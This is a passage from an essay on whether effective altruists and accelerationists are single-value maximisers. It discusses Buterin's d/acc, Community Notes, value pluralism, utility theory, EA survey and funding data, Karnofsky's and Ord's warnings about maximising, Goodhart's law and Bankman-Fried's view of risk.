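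Buterin admits that some technologies are difficult to classify, but says that "freedom" is also a useful idea despite its blurred edges. A more serious problem is that good defence in one field may do nothing in another, since secure computers won't stop a biological virus. His environmental examples were also slow disasters that people had decades to correct. He writes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. But a superintelligent AI might leave nobody to build the next version, a risk he recognises when he says AI deserves unusual caution.

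Buterin says d/acc has roots in effective altruists' writing on "differential technology development", which means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. So a person can adopt much of d/acc while trying to do the most good, and some funders of pandemic defences presumably do.

### Eight years or four

Buterin applied the same idea to AI when he debated Verdon. According to an account by the news service PANews, relayed by Coinlive, he doesn't oppose artificial general intelligence but thinks reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He wasn't sure humanity could choose the slower path.

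His numbers can be compared with the earlier illustration, in which each year of delay means 20 million deaths. Four years would mean 80 million deaths, so the delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Four hundred years would mean 8 billion deaths, roughly the number of people now alive, so the delay would only break even if it turned certain extinction into certain safety. But for a strong longtermist who thought a trillion trillion future lives were at stake, cutting the risk by one part in a hundred trillion would justify the four hundred years. Buterin rejects that wait outright, so he evidently isn't counting possible future people that way.

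He also told Verdon that computing power can't speed up the slow work of taking individual people and their circumstances into account. He used the phrase "extremely imbalanced acceleration" to describe how some people build advanced technology while others in the same American city have no home. You couldn't see that gap in a rising average or a higher place on the Kardashev scale. Verdon could fairly answer that homelessness in a rich city usually has more to do with housing policy than with technology arriving too fast.

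A 2026 post by Buterin, which Erdscribe summarises, sets two conditions for a good future with AI. The world must not blow up, and people must keep their freedom, which they could lose to AI systems or to other people who use them. Because he leaves the rest of the future open, these conditions work more like constraints than like a value to maximise.

### Arguments that can justify anything

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Buterin turned from what the movements want to how their members argue. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for clever reasoning that leads to a foolish conclusion. Buterin calls a style of argument galaxy brain resistant if people can't easily use it to defend whatever they already wanted to do.

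Buterin thinks arguments about the far future are too easy to use to justify harmful plans. Supporters of a plan that looks harmful now can always claim it will bring benefits in a thousand years, and nobody can check. Arguments from inevitability have the same weakness. A company can excuse taking people's jobs by saying AI will take them whatever anyone does, and it often has a stake in making that prediction come true. Buterin is also suspicious of people who seek power so that they can do good with it later, because a fraud would say the same thing as a sincere person until they got it.

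None of this shows that a particular argument is wrong, since people can abuse good arguments too. Seawalls and pensions, for example, make sense only because of their distant benefits. Buterin advises people to keep some firm rules without reopening them whenever a clever case appears, and to notice when their income or friendships depend on reaching a certain conclusion. An effective altruist who takes side-constraints seriously already keeps such rules. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, an investor in AI, or the founder of a cryptocurrency would find it harder to follow the advice about income and friendships.

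### Two other alternatives

Jason Crawford, whose Roots of Progress organisation promotes science and industry, supported neither EA nor e/acc when he wrote about them in late 2023. He found effective altruists too focused on what might go wrong. He loved e/acc's boldness but thought the movement was mostly a mood, with no serious answers about risk or governance. He sees safety as a part of progress that engineers and institutions achieve, not a brake on it.

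Crawford says he generally agrees with Buterin, but he is hardly a pluralist in Berlin's sense. He has suggested humanism as the basis for measuring progress, though he admits the idea needs much more work. He says far less than Buterin about who should hold power, so he might be satisfied with a single competent authority that made people richer and safer.

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), the economist Glen Weyl and six co-authors, including Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and Danielle Allen, objected to the aim of building autonomous machines that outperform people. They argued that this aim treats intelligence as something a single machine can have, when much of it comes from people working together, and that it leaves decisions to an engineering elite. They wanted money and talent to go instead to a variety of tools that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online consultations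 on new laws. They also called the pursuit of autonomous AI unproductive. That claim has not held up well, but their objection to who controls the technology doesn't depend on it.

Buterin asks whether a technology defends people and spreads power. Weyl's group also asks whether the people it affects took part in making it. For example, a distant company might supply a town with excellent air filters without giving anyone there a say. Nielsen makes a similar criticism of EA, e/acc and d/acc. He calls them all versions of "technocratic capitalism", in which technology is done to people even when it helps them, though he thinks this is less true of Buterin's version, d/acc.

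### What happens when values clash?

Pluralism seems to offer no guidance when people need it most. If freedom and safety conflict and neither outranks the other, a government seems to have no basis for choosing between them. The political theorist George Crowder made a version of this objection to Berlin in 1994. Berlin wanted to protect liberty, but pluralism denies that any value, including liberty, always comes first.

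Berlin and the philosopher Bernard Williams replied that people can have good reasons in a particular case without having a rule for every case. A parent with one spare evening can see that a child's school play matters more than a friend's birthday drinks, but that visiting the friend in hospital would matter more than the play. That is true, but it helps less with strangers, because a parent who judges badly can apologise, while citizens who disagree about banning a technology need some way to settle it.

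Buterin's favourite answer is a procedure. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and vote on one another's corrections. The system doesn't simply count the votes. As Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours, it estimates how much of a note's support comes from people's political leanings and how much comes from the note itself. Roughly, it fits this equation:

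approval = the note's helpfulness + the reader's friendliness + (the reader's polarity × the note's polarity)

Suppose 150 left-wing readers and 50 right-wing readers vote on two notes. Left-wing readers have a polarity of −1 and right-wing readers +1, and friendliness is zero for everyone.

| | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Total votes | Polarity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
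| Note A | 150 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 150 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 90 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 120 | 0 | 0.6 |

Note A gets more votes, but the method rates Note B as more helpful because both sides like it equally. No official has to decide what is true. The method suits factual corrections, which Buterin found made up most of its highest-rated notes. It is less useful for deciding whether to hold a war-crimes trial or grant an amnesty, because there may be no option that both sides approve of.

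### Every budget sets a price

An effective altruist might say that pluralists also put everything on one scale, but without looking at the numbers. When a city spends $5 million on a concert hall instead of safer roads, its councillors have decided that the hall is worth more than the lives the roads would have saved, whether or not they discuss those lives.

Failing to compare how many lives different programmes save can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a road agency prevents a death for every $2 million it spends, while a chemicals agency spends $20 million for each. Moving $20 million from chemicals to roads would prevent ten deaths and allow one. Pluralists might say that the two cases differ because drivers accept some risk and people who drink polluted water don't. If they have no such reason, they should move the money, and nothing in Berlin or Stocker supports leaving it where it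 saves fewer lives.

The pluralist's better reply is that the price implied by one decision needn't apply to the next. The councillors may think a first concert hall is worth $5 million to their city without thinking a second would be, or that they should sell parks to pay for it. Similarly, Stocker's walker prefers some days to others without placing a fixed value on solitude. But this reply makes it harder to catch councillors who favour a project for bad reasons, because they can always say that this case was different.

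### Does balance protect whatever exists?

"Balance" does poorly by the standard of *Galaxy brain resistance*, because almost any decision can be described as a balance between two things. People who are comfortable now also have the most to gain from keeping things as they are. In a country where half the voters wanted to keep slavery, a system that promoted only what both sides approved would not have promoted abolition. Berlin thought the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering. That gives a pluralist a firm reason to oppose slavery, but it puts one consideration ahead of compromise.

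Defence has a similar bias. The mountains that protected the Swiss would protect a dictator just as well, and North Korea is also mountainous. Buterin therefore needs his separate preference for spreading power.

He developed that idea in a December 2025 essay, *Balance of power*. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he thinks people value the progress that governments, companies and uncontrolled civil society each produce but fear any of them becoming too strong. He proposes to weaken monopolies by building tools that work with their products with or without the owners' approval, as ad blockers do. CryptoNewz's *Ethereum's Buterin reveals how to fight soulless centralization* quotes his solution as "mandate more diffusion". He wants people to be able to have a large effect on the world without dominating it. The balance he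 proposes would require large changes, including less power for today's largest technology companies.

But someone has to impose the mandate. *The concentration of power in AI labs* describes Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only inside a framework that coordinates local groups, sets boundaries and steps in when things go wrong. In a 2023 poll, Buterin asked people whether they would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolised or delayed for ten years, and they overwhelmingly chose delay. Yet a worldwide delay would need an enforcer too. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that pausing AI would probably take something close to a global government, and that all sorts of people would then try to seize control of it for their own purposes. He suggested that anyone tempted by the idea should imagine giving the job to a major government picked at random.

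He has nonetheless sketched a way to do it as a last resort. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover every machine or none, so the three couldn't switch off a rival's computers and leave their own running. But any one of them could stop the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign.

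## Does either movement really have only one value?

When critics say that a movement "has one value", they could mean that its members think only one thing is good in itself, that they believe they can compare any two goods and say which matters more, that they always choose the option that scores highest, or that they organise their whole lives around a single aim. Any one of these can be true of a person when the other three are false.

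Suppose a man thinks that only pleasure is good. He doesn't believe there is any answer to whether a hot bath gives him more pleasure than a crossword, so he does whichever he thinks of first, and his theory hardly affects how he lives. His sister thinks that friendship, knowledge and beauty are all good in themselves. She can say which of any two jobs would be better overall, but she took the first one that seemed good enough and hasn't looked for another since.

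A chess player maximises when she chooses the move that gives her the best chance of winning. She also cares about many other things, and she couldn't say how many wins would make up for missing a friend's wedding. A father who left his career to look after his disabled son has organised his life around one aim, but he still thinks music and travel are good, and he can't weigh them against his son's comfort. He isn't maximising, because he does what his son needs each day without asking whether anyone could do more.

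GiveWell's staff use spreadsheets to compare charities and look for the best, but that doesn't show that they think only one thing is good. A chess player can look for the best move and still care about things other than chess.

### One function, many values

A famous theorem makes it tempting to think that a consistent person must have one value underneath. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices under risk are consistent acts as if they were maximising the average of a single function. By "consistent" they meant that the person meets four conditions:

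- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in someone's preferences, there are odds at which they would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on A or C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, if the other half of the gamble is the same.

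The function gives each outcome a number, which economists call its utility. The person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

Ruth, for example, is a chemist who cares about three things: living near her elderly father, doing interesting research and singing in a good choir. We can assign a utility of 1 to a life with all three and 0 to a life with none. To measure any other life, we look for a gamble between those two that Ruth likes exactly as much. She is indifferent between a life with only her father nearby and the choir, and a gamble with an 80% chance of all three and a 20% chance of none, so that life has a utility of 0.8.

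| Ruth's life contains | Utility |
|---|---|
| Father, research and choir | 1 |
| Father and choir | 0.8 |
| Research and choir | 0.35 |
| None of them | 0 |

Ruth now has her father and the choir, but her work is dull. A laboratory offers her a job in another city that also has a good choir, but her father may refuse to move. If there is a 75% chance that he will come, taking the job has an average utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 0.84, so she should go. If the chance is only 60%, the average is 0.74 and she should stay. The two choices are equally good when the chance that he will come is about 69%.

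Ruth has three values, though she maximises one function. The 0.8 reflects only which gambles she would accept, not an amount of some substance that fathers and choirs both supply. She doesn't have to add her goods together either. If her father loves to hear her sing, having both may be worth more to her than the two separately, which is the kind of whole that Stocker said a simple sum would miss. She also cares more about her own father than about anyone else's, so she isn't a utilitarian. Utilitarians use the word "utility" too, but they mean well-being by it.

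A miser who cared only about money would also maximise a function, so a critic can't tell how many values someone has from the fact that they maximise one. A better test is to vary one thing and hold everything else fixed. If Ruth is offered two lives with the same pleasure, friendships and pride in her work, but with singing in only one, and she still prefers the life with singing, she values singing for its own sake.

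Researchers who study values sometimes conflate these ideas. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and states that monism "corresponds with utilitarianism, economic utility and rational choice theory". That is right about classical utilitarians, but Ruth follows rational choice theory without being a monist. The review's scoring was more careful than that remark, because it recorded separately whether each paper was monist, whether it treated values as measurable and whether it relied on utility theory. The review also fairly criticises most of the papers for never defining values and using people's preferences as a stand-in. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences too, and their theorem can't show that what Ruth prefers is good.

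### Pluralists who reject the theorem's conditions

Some pluralists think a sensible person can break one of the four conditions. The philosopher Joseph Raz rejected completeness. A school-leaver might find that life as a potter is neither better nor worse than life as a nurse. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for potters would make pottery the better choice, but few people would think it did. Raz concluded that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Mathematicians can still represent the school-leaver's preferences, but they need several functions, some ranking pottery higher and others nursing.

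Anyone who ranks one good above every amount of another violates continuity. W. D. Ross, a pluralist of the 1930s, thought that virtue, knowledge and pleasure were all good, but that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. Someone who applied this to gambles would never risk their virtue for extra pleasure, even if the chance of losing it were one in a trillion. An effective altruist who refused to accept even the slightest chance of telling a lie would also violate continuity.

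Independence conflicts with a common idea of fairness, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967. Suppose a mother has one concert ticket and two children who want it equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to the elder. If she obeyed independence, she couldn't prefer the coin toss, because she considers the two results equally good.

A defender of the theorem can reply that "the elder gets the ticket after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the elder gets the ticket because Mum chose her". That makes the mother consistent again, but it weakens the theorem. If we can divide outcomes this finely, we can make almost any set of choices look consistent, and we then learn very little from the resulting function about what the person cares about.

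### What effective altruists say they value

Surveys give critics some support. Rethink Charity (2019) collected 2,513 valid responses from effective altruists and found that 80.7% identified with consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right. Most of these consequentialists were utilitarians. *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017) breaks down the 2015 answers in more detail and describes the 2017 answers as extremely similar.

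| Moral view, EA survey of 2015 | Share |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 56% |
| Other consequentialist | 13% |
| Virtue ethics | 5% |
| Deontology (an ethics of duties) | 3% |
| No opinion, or unfamiliar with the terms | 22% |

Professional philosophers are much less consequentialist. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 31% of 1,741 respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

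Utilitarians think that well-being is the only thing good in itself, so more than half of the respondents in 2015 chose a label that implies a single value. But the surveys mostly reached people who follow the movement's own media, and Rethink Charity warned that nobody knows what a representative sample would look like. The 2019 figure is also seven years old and covers all consequentialists, who can value things other than well-being, such as art or ancient forests.

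Even people who care only about well-being can disagree about whether it is one thing. Some think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Others think friendship, knowledge and achievement each make a life go better, whether or not they make it more pleasant. An effective altruist in the second group has several values in any ordinary sense, but still gives no weight to a forest that does nothing for any person or animal.

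Utilitarian effective altruists don't all want the same future either. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky describes some members who think, roughly, that the more people there are in the far future the better, and others who put preventing suffering first and think nearly the opposite. If a future has a million people, of whom 99% have lives worth 10 units each and 1% have terrible lives worth −50 each, the total is 9.4 million units. Doubling the population would raise the total to 18.8 million, which is better for anyone who adds up the good and the bad. But it would also double the suffering, from 500,000 units to a million, and somebody who counts only suffering would consider that future twice as bad.

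Each group may be maximising one quantity, but the movement as a whole isn't, because one group wants more of what the other wants less of. Karnofsky reports that in practice the groups try hard to cooperate. Their disagreement wouldn't reassure anyone who feared what either group might do if it had enough power to act alone.

### What they pay for

Effective altruists also disagree about causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of about 1,850 members. Around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. On average, respondents would give 36.6% of the movement's resources to people alive now, 35.0% to the long-term future, 24.3% to animals alive now and 10.0% to other causes. These averages add up to about 106%, so they are only rough. The most engaged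 members would give more to the long-term future, but still only 38.9%.

Longtermism has not come to dominate effective altruists' opinions. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports slightly less agreement with it than in 2022. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers a separate survey, describes effective altruists as lukewarm about longtermism. That description is based mainly on their answers about whether they welcomed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and whether they wanted those causes to be its main focus. A person could believe that the far future matters most and still answer no to both.

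A movement can support several causes for the sake of one value. Malaria nets, bigger cages for hens and protection against pandemics can all improve well-being, and effective altruists may divide their support because they are unsure which does the most. Averaging members' spending preferences can also mislead. If a third of members wanted to spend everything on AI, a third on malaria and a third on animals, the average would be an even split that no member wanted.

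The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has to make one set of decisions. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion in 2025. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) roughly estimates how Coefficient Giving divided that money and how the total compares with the about $2 billion that moved through the whole network of effective-giving organisations.

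| Cause | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Whole network, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks, such as AI and pandemics | 50% | 30% |
| Global health | 35% | 50% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | not listed separately | 5% |
| Other or hard to classify | 5% | 5% |

Outsiders who rely on Coefficient Giving's public list of grants may get a different picture. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) noted that the list might omit up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

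The split is already changing. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on 30 November that Coefficient Giving and its main partner would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. The $1 billion for 2026 is about as much as Coefficient Giving spent on all its causes in 2025. A funder that based every decision on Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid figures wouldn't spend this much on malaria. But Reid defends the decision entirely by how many lives the money can save and how cheaply, so it is better evidence that the movement has more than one cause than that it has more than one value.

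According to its letter, Coefficient Giving has also tried to make the last dollar it spends do about the same amount of good in every fund, moving money whenever one fund offers more. Within global health this is fairly straightforward, because staff can move money from vaccines to nets if the nets save more lives. Choosing between malaria and chicken welfare requires a view about how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's life. The chief executive writes that staff try to equalise returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and describes some budget decisions as choices between worldviews. The funder therefore maximises within its causes much more consistently than it compares them.

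Few effective altruists seem to organise their whole lives around the movement's aim. Karnofsky thinks most take a job at an organisation with an important mission, give an unusual amount to carefully chosen charities, perhaps stop eating meat, and otherwise live much as they would have anyway. He finds them far more single-minded in their writing than in their behaviour, though he worries about circles where people show off how extreme they are willing to be. This is one insider's impression, but the Giving What We Can pledge supports it, since members may keep most of their income.

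### Yudkowsky on the complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres place in the TESCREAL bundle, made one of the clearest arguments against having a single value. In essays from 2007 to 2009, he argued that human values have many parts and that no short formula captures them. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it gave people many separate desires, including curiosity, loyalty, a sense of humour and a dislike of boredom, which they now value for their own sake.

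Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that he wants scientific discoveries to be real. A pill that gave scientists the joy of discovery without the discovery would leave out something he cares about. In *Value Is Fragile*, he imagined minds that share almost every human value except the dislike of boredom. They might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. A human would think such a future nearly worthless, even though the minds lacked only that one value.

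Yudkowsky combines this view about values with a firm belief in maximising. He thinks an ideally rational agent would maximise expected utility, and he was willing to weigh torture against dust specks. Like Ruth, but on a larger scale, he puts many values into one function. Crary's objection to ranking everything still applies to him, but the accusation that he reduces everything to one good does not. His view does not defend effective altruists who think that only pleasure matters against that accusation.

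### What accelerationists value

Accelerationists' founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, names more goals than their critics usually mention. Jezos and bayeslord want civilisation to capture free energy and turn it into utility. They also want growth, more intelligence in the universe, and "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread to the stars. They don't rank these goals, because they expect them to advance together. In their view, a cleverer civilisation should find more energy, more energy should let it grow, and conscious minds should outcompete unconscious ones.

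Comparing four imaginary civilisations that achieve different combinations of goals can show which goals matter for their own sake. The numbers are invented, and "growth" means growth in power use.

| Civilisation | Power use | Thinking done | Conscious beings | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 1,000 | 10 | 1 billion | 0% |
| Archive | 10 | 1,000 | none | 0% |
| Garden | 10 | 10 | 1 trillion | 0% |
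| Frontier | 10 | 10 | 1 billion | 5% |

Each of four civilisations ranks first on one measure. The Foundry uses most of its energy in heavy industry. The Archive consists of extremely efficient machines that think without feeling anything. The Garden is full of people living well, and the Frontier is small but expanding.

An accelerationist might choose the Frontier, because at 5% growth a year it would use as much power as the Foundry within about 95 years. But no civilisation can sustain that growth forever on a finite supply of energy, so the Frontier's supporters would eventually have to decide what the growth was for.

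Verdon's statements support different choices. His claim that civilisation should climb the Kardashev scale favours the Foundry, while his claim that intelligence is "the ultimate good" favours the Archive, which does a hundred times as much thinking as any of the others. But he and a colleague have also called the loss of all consciousness the worst possible outcome, and nobody in the Archive is conscious. Unless he drops one of those claims, he values both intelligence and consciousness. That fits his brief admission to Leahy that free energy and growth weren't the only things he valued for their own sake.

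Jezos and bayeslord never define "utility", so the word doesn't clearly combine these goals into one. In much of the text, it appears to mean whatever helps civilisation survive and grow. In that case, they are advising civilisation to grow so that it can capture more of whatever helps it grow, which is circular. If "utility" instead means whatever people happen to want, then e/acc has as many values as people do, and a town that chooses a quiet park over a power station is creating utility.

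E/acc can also be read as maximising nothing. Jezos and bayeslord describe it as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and they doubt that anyone can steer a society towards a chosen objective. An accelerationist might support open competition in the way that a person can support free elections without backing any party. But someone who will accept any winner has no grounds to object if the Archive wins. Jezos and bayeslord predict that unconscious minds will lose, but that isn't a reason to prefer conscious ones.

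### What would settle it

Better survey questions could settle much of the argument about effective altruists. Researchers could describe two worlds with equal well-being that differ only in whether people keep their promises to the dead, or whether a rare species of beetle survives, instead of asking members to pick a label. Members who judged the two worlds equally good would be monists about well-being. Researchers could also publish how each individual would divide the movement's money, which would show whether individuals support a mix of causes or the averages look balanced only because different people favour different causes.

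If Coefficient Giving ever estimated that money did a hundred times as much good in one cause as in another, its response would help show whether it has only one value. Moving nearly all its money to the first cause would suggest that it measures good on a single scale. If it kept funding both, its staff could either distrust the estimate or think each cause has a separate claim on the money, and its published reasoning might show which.

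Nobody seems to have surveyed accelerationists in the same way, so the evidence about them comes mostly from a few prominent people. A useful survey would ask supporters to choose between the Archive and the Garden, assuming that both would last equally long and that the Archive would win any contest between them. They couldn't then answer that unconscious minds are bound to lose. Anyone who chose the Garden would have to accept that competition can produce the wrong winner.

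## When does maximising one thing destroy the rest?

A person with several values can still damage most of them by pursuing one too hard. Parents who love their children and also want to do well at work sometimes realise they have hardly seen the children for a year. So even if neither movement reduces everything to one value, its members could still do harm by maximising one of their values. Some of the people who have worried most about this are effective altruists.

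### Karnofsky's warning

Holden Karnofsky published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* on 2 September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. He had come to think that effective altruism's central idea, doing the most good possible, was itself open to criticism. He had long thought that critics should focus on how the community behaved, because it was hard to see what could be wrong with that idea.

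He argued that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone unsure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists can't be sure, because they can't define or measure "the good" and they disagree about what it is. Following their central idea without reservation would therefore be dangerous.

Karnofsky worried most about honesty. Utilitarians disagree about whether a charity should exaggerate its results to raise more money. He imagined that 80% of utilitarian effective altruists decided in favour of honesty and 20% decided against it. The community would then be unusually dishonest, and some of the 80% might reconsider, because honesty works less well among people who cheat. He also expected anyone who derived every action from a single goal to be a bad friend.

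One objection is that people who lie for a goal are maximising badly, because lying loses other people's trust and a sensible maximiser would take that into account. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought dishonesty would be bad for most of the goals an effective altruist might have, but he doubted that anyone could show this convincingly enough to persuade nearly everybody. A dishonest minority would be enough to do the damage, so spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. He also thought honesty was good in itself, and said he would be uneasy about a case for lying even if he couldn't fault the reasoning.

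Four days later a commenter called Ardenlk replied that most of the pressure on effective altruists is already towards moderation, because they want to be liked, grew up with ordinary morality, want normal family lives and are afraid of embarrassing one another. Ardenlk could think of fewer pressures towards extremes, such as wanting to look hardcore. Ardenlk also suggested that confusion about the good might protect people from the dangers of maximising it, because confused people hedge their bets.

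Ardenlk may well be right about the average member, but that doesn't fully answer Karnofsky, who was worried about a minority. A junior researcher who shares an office and hopes for promotion has far more reasons to seem reasonable than a billionaire whose friends all work for him. Confusion also protects only the people who notice that they are confused.

### Ord on the last fifth of the effort

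In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do* (2023), Toby Ord uses the example of a swimmer to explain how maximising goes wrong. A swimmer who begins to train seriously eats better, finds a better coach and works on their technique. They feel fit and still have time for their family. To go from 80% effort to 100%, they have to do things they had avoided because the downsides were too great, such as giving up hobbies, neglecting relationships, risking injury and perhaps taking steroids, and they become only slightly faster.

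Ord thinks maximising one thing destroys the rest because people usually start with the steps that help a lot and sacrifice little, so by the end only steps that help a little and sacrifice a great deal remain. Stopping slightly short therefore gives up very little of the goal and protects nearly everything else. He suggests that effective altruists aim to do "most of the good" they can.

Ord has another argument for people who are certain that only happiness matters. Suppose Amir cares about poverty and has gone back to eating meat, while his friend Beth cares about farm animals. If Amir gives up meat and Beth donates to his favourite charity in return, both think the world has improved, although neither would have made the change alone. Ord calls this moral trade. People who spend all their time and money on their own top cause have nothing left to trade.

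The swimmer's problem isn't universal, though. Someone who collects tins for a food bank may give up no more for the five-hundredth tin than for the fifth. Whether the last steps towards maximising one good seriously damage the others depends on how the goods are related.

### When one good can replace another

Suppose somebody has 100 units of effort to divide between two goods, x and y. The table gives the total value that each of three divisions produces under three assumptions about how the goods combine.

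| Effort on x and y | Neither good can replace the other: √(xy) | Each can partly replace the other: (√x + √y)² / 4 | Either can replace the other: 0.9x + 0.1y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 30 | 40 | 82 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 | 25 | 90 |

If the value of two goods, x and y, is √(xy), each is worthless without the other, like seeds and water, so putting everything into x produces no value. If their value is 0.9x + 0.1y, one unit of x is always worth nine units of y, and putting everything into x is the best choice. A donor choosing between two malaria charities, one of which saves nine times as many lives per dollar, is roughly in the second case, at least until the better charity runs out of people to help.

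If the total is √(xy), Ord's cliff appears at the end. Moving from 50 units of x to 80 lowers the total from 50 to 40. Moving from 99 units to 100 lowers it from about 10 to 0, so the last unit reduces the total about as much as the 30 units between 50 and 80. If the total is 0.9x + 0.1y, there is no cliff, because each unit moved from y to x adds 0.8.

Critics who say that maximising one value destroys the others are therefore right about some goods and wrong about others, and people can't always tell which kind they are maximising. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the political scientist James Scott's account of German forestry. From the eighteenth century, foresters who wanted more timber planted trees in regular rows and cleared away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the undergrowth had sheltered animals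 and fed the soil. Without it, storms and disease killed trees more easily, and foresters eventually had to bring in fertiliser and reintroduce birds and insects.

The foresters wanted timber, and in pursuing it they damaged the forest's ability to produce it. For several generations, their results suggested that they could do without everything else in the forest.

### Goodhart's law

People often have to pursue a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for what they want. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once they try hard to maximise it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes teachers who drill pupils for an exam instead of helping them understand the subject, and universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish. The scientists respond by publishing more papers with less in each.

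A proxy can mislead even when nobody games it. Suppose a funder compares 1,000 projects whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder measures each project with an error that is independent of its true value and just as variable. On average, the top-scoring project will score about 4.6 but be worth only about 2.3.

The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The measured scores add merit and luck, each with a standard deviation of 1, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because the two vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average.

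The funder is disappointed, but choosing the top project was still sensible. A project picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and even with a perfect measure the funder would find one worth only 3.24. The malaria-net estimates that 80,000 Hours discussed fell by far more than half, although children's risk of dying of malaria had also fallen in the meantime.

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning enormous ones are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Suppose one estimate in a hundred contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds anything from tens to thousands to the score. Among 1,000 projects, about ten will contain blunders, and the one with the biggest blunder will rank first. Because the blunder has nothing to do with merit, that project is on average no better than one picked at random.

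| How the funder chooses | Average true value with bell-curve errors | Average true value with occasional blunders |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest score out of 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0 |
| Takes the first project that scores above 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 |

When errors follow a bell curve, a project with a very high score is most likely both fairly good and fairly lucky, but when errors are heavy-tailed, it is most likely an ordinary project whose value was greatly overestimated. Heavy-tailed errors also stop a wider search from helping. If a funder looked at a million projects instead of a thousand, the top scorer would truly be worth about 3.4 with bell-curve errors, but with heavy-tailed errors it would usually just be a project with a larger error.

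Estimates about the far future probably have heavy-tailed errors, because people produce them by multiplying several guesses. If three guesses are each ten times too high, the answer is a thousand times too high. This doesn't show that the case for asteroid searches is wrong, but a mistake is a much more likely explanation when one project appears to do twelve million times as much good per dollar as another than when it appears to do twice as much.

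The worst result so far is a project of average value, but a proxy becomes destructive when the easiest ways to raise it do harm. Ord mentions hospitals that meet a target for waiting times by giving patients worse care. A surgeon can also achieve a high survival rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients, and a health service that promoted surgeons by survival rate might do worse than one that promoted them at random.

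### Double or nothing

Maximising can also lead to ruin when the goal is right and every number is correct. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about human welfare in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, recorded in January 2022. A risk-neutral person values a gamble and a certainty equally if their average results are the same. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes.

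Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of losing everything, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral player should always play again.

| Rounds played | Average number of Earths | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so |
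|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1 in 29 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 |

After 20 rounds the average is up by 49%, but only because of a one-in-700,000 chance of having more than a million Earths. In almost every case nothing is left. Under this rule the player has no reason to stop after 20 rounds, and someone who follows it forever is certain to lose everything, although each round looked worth playing.

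Bankman-Fried didn't simply say yes. He first said he was assuming that the two Earths couldn't affect each other, since otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds. But when Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence, he answered that he might instead gamble it into "an enormously valuable existence".

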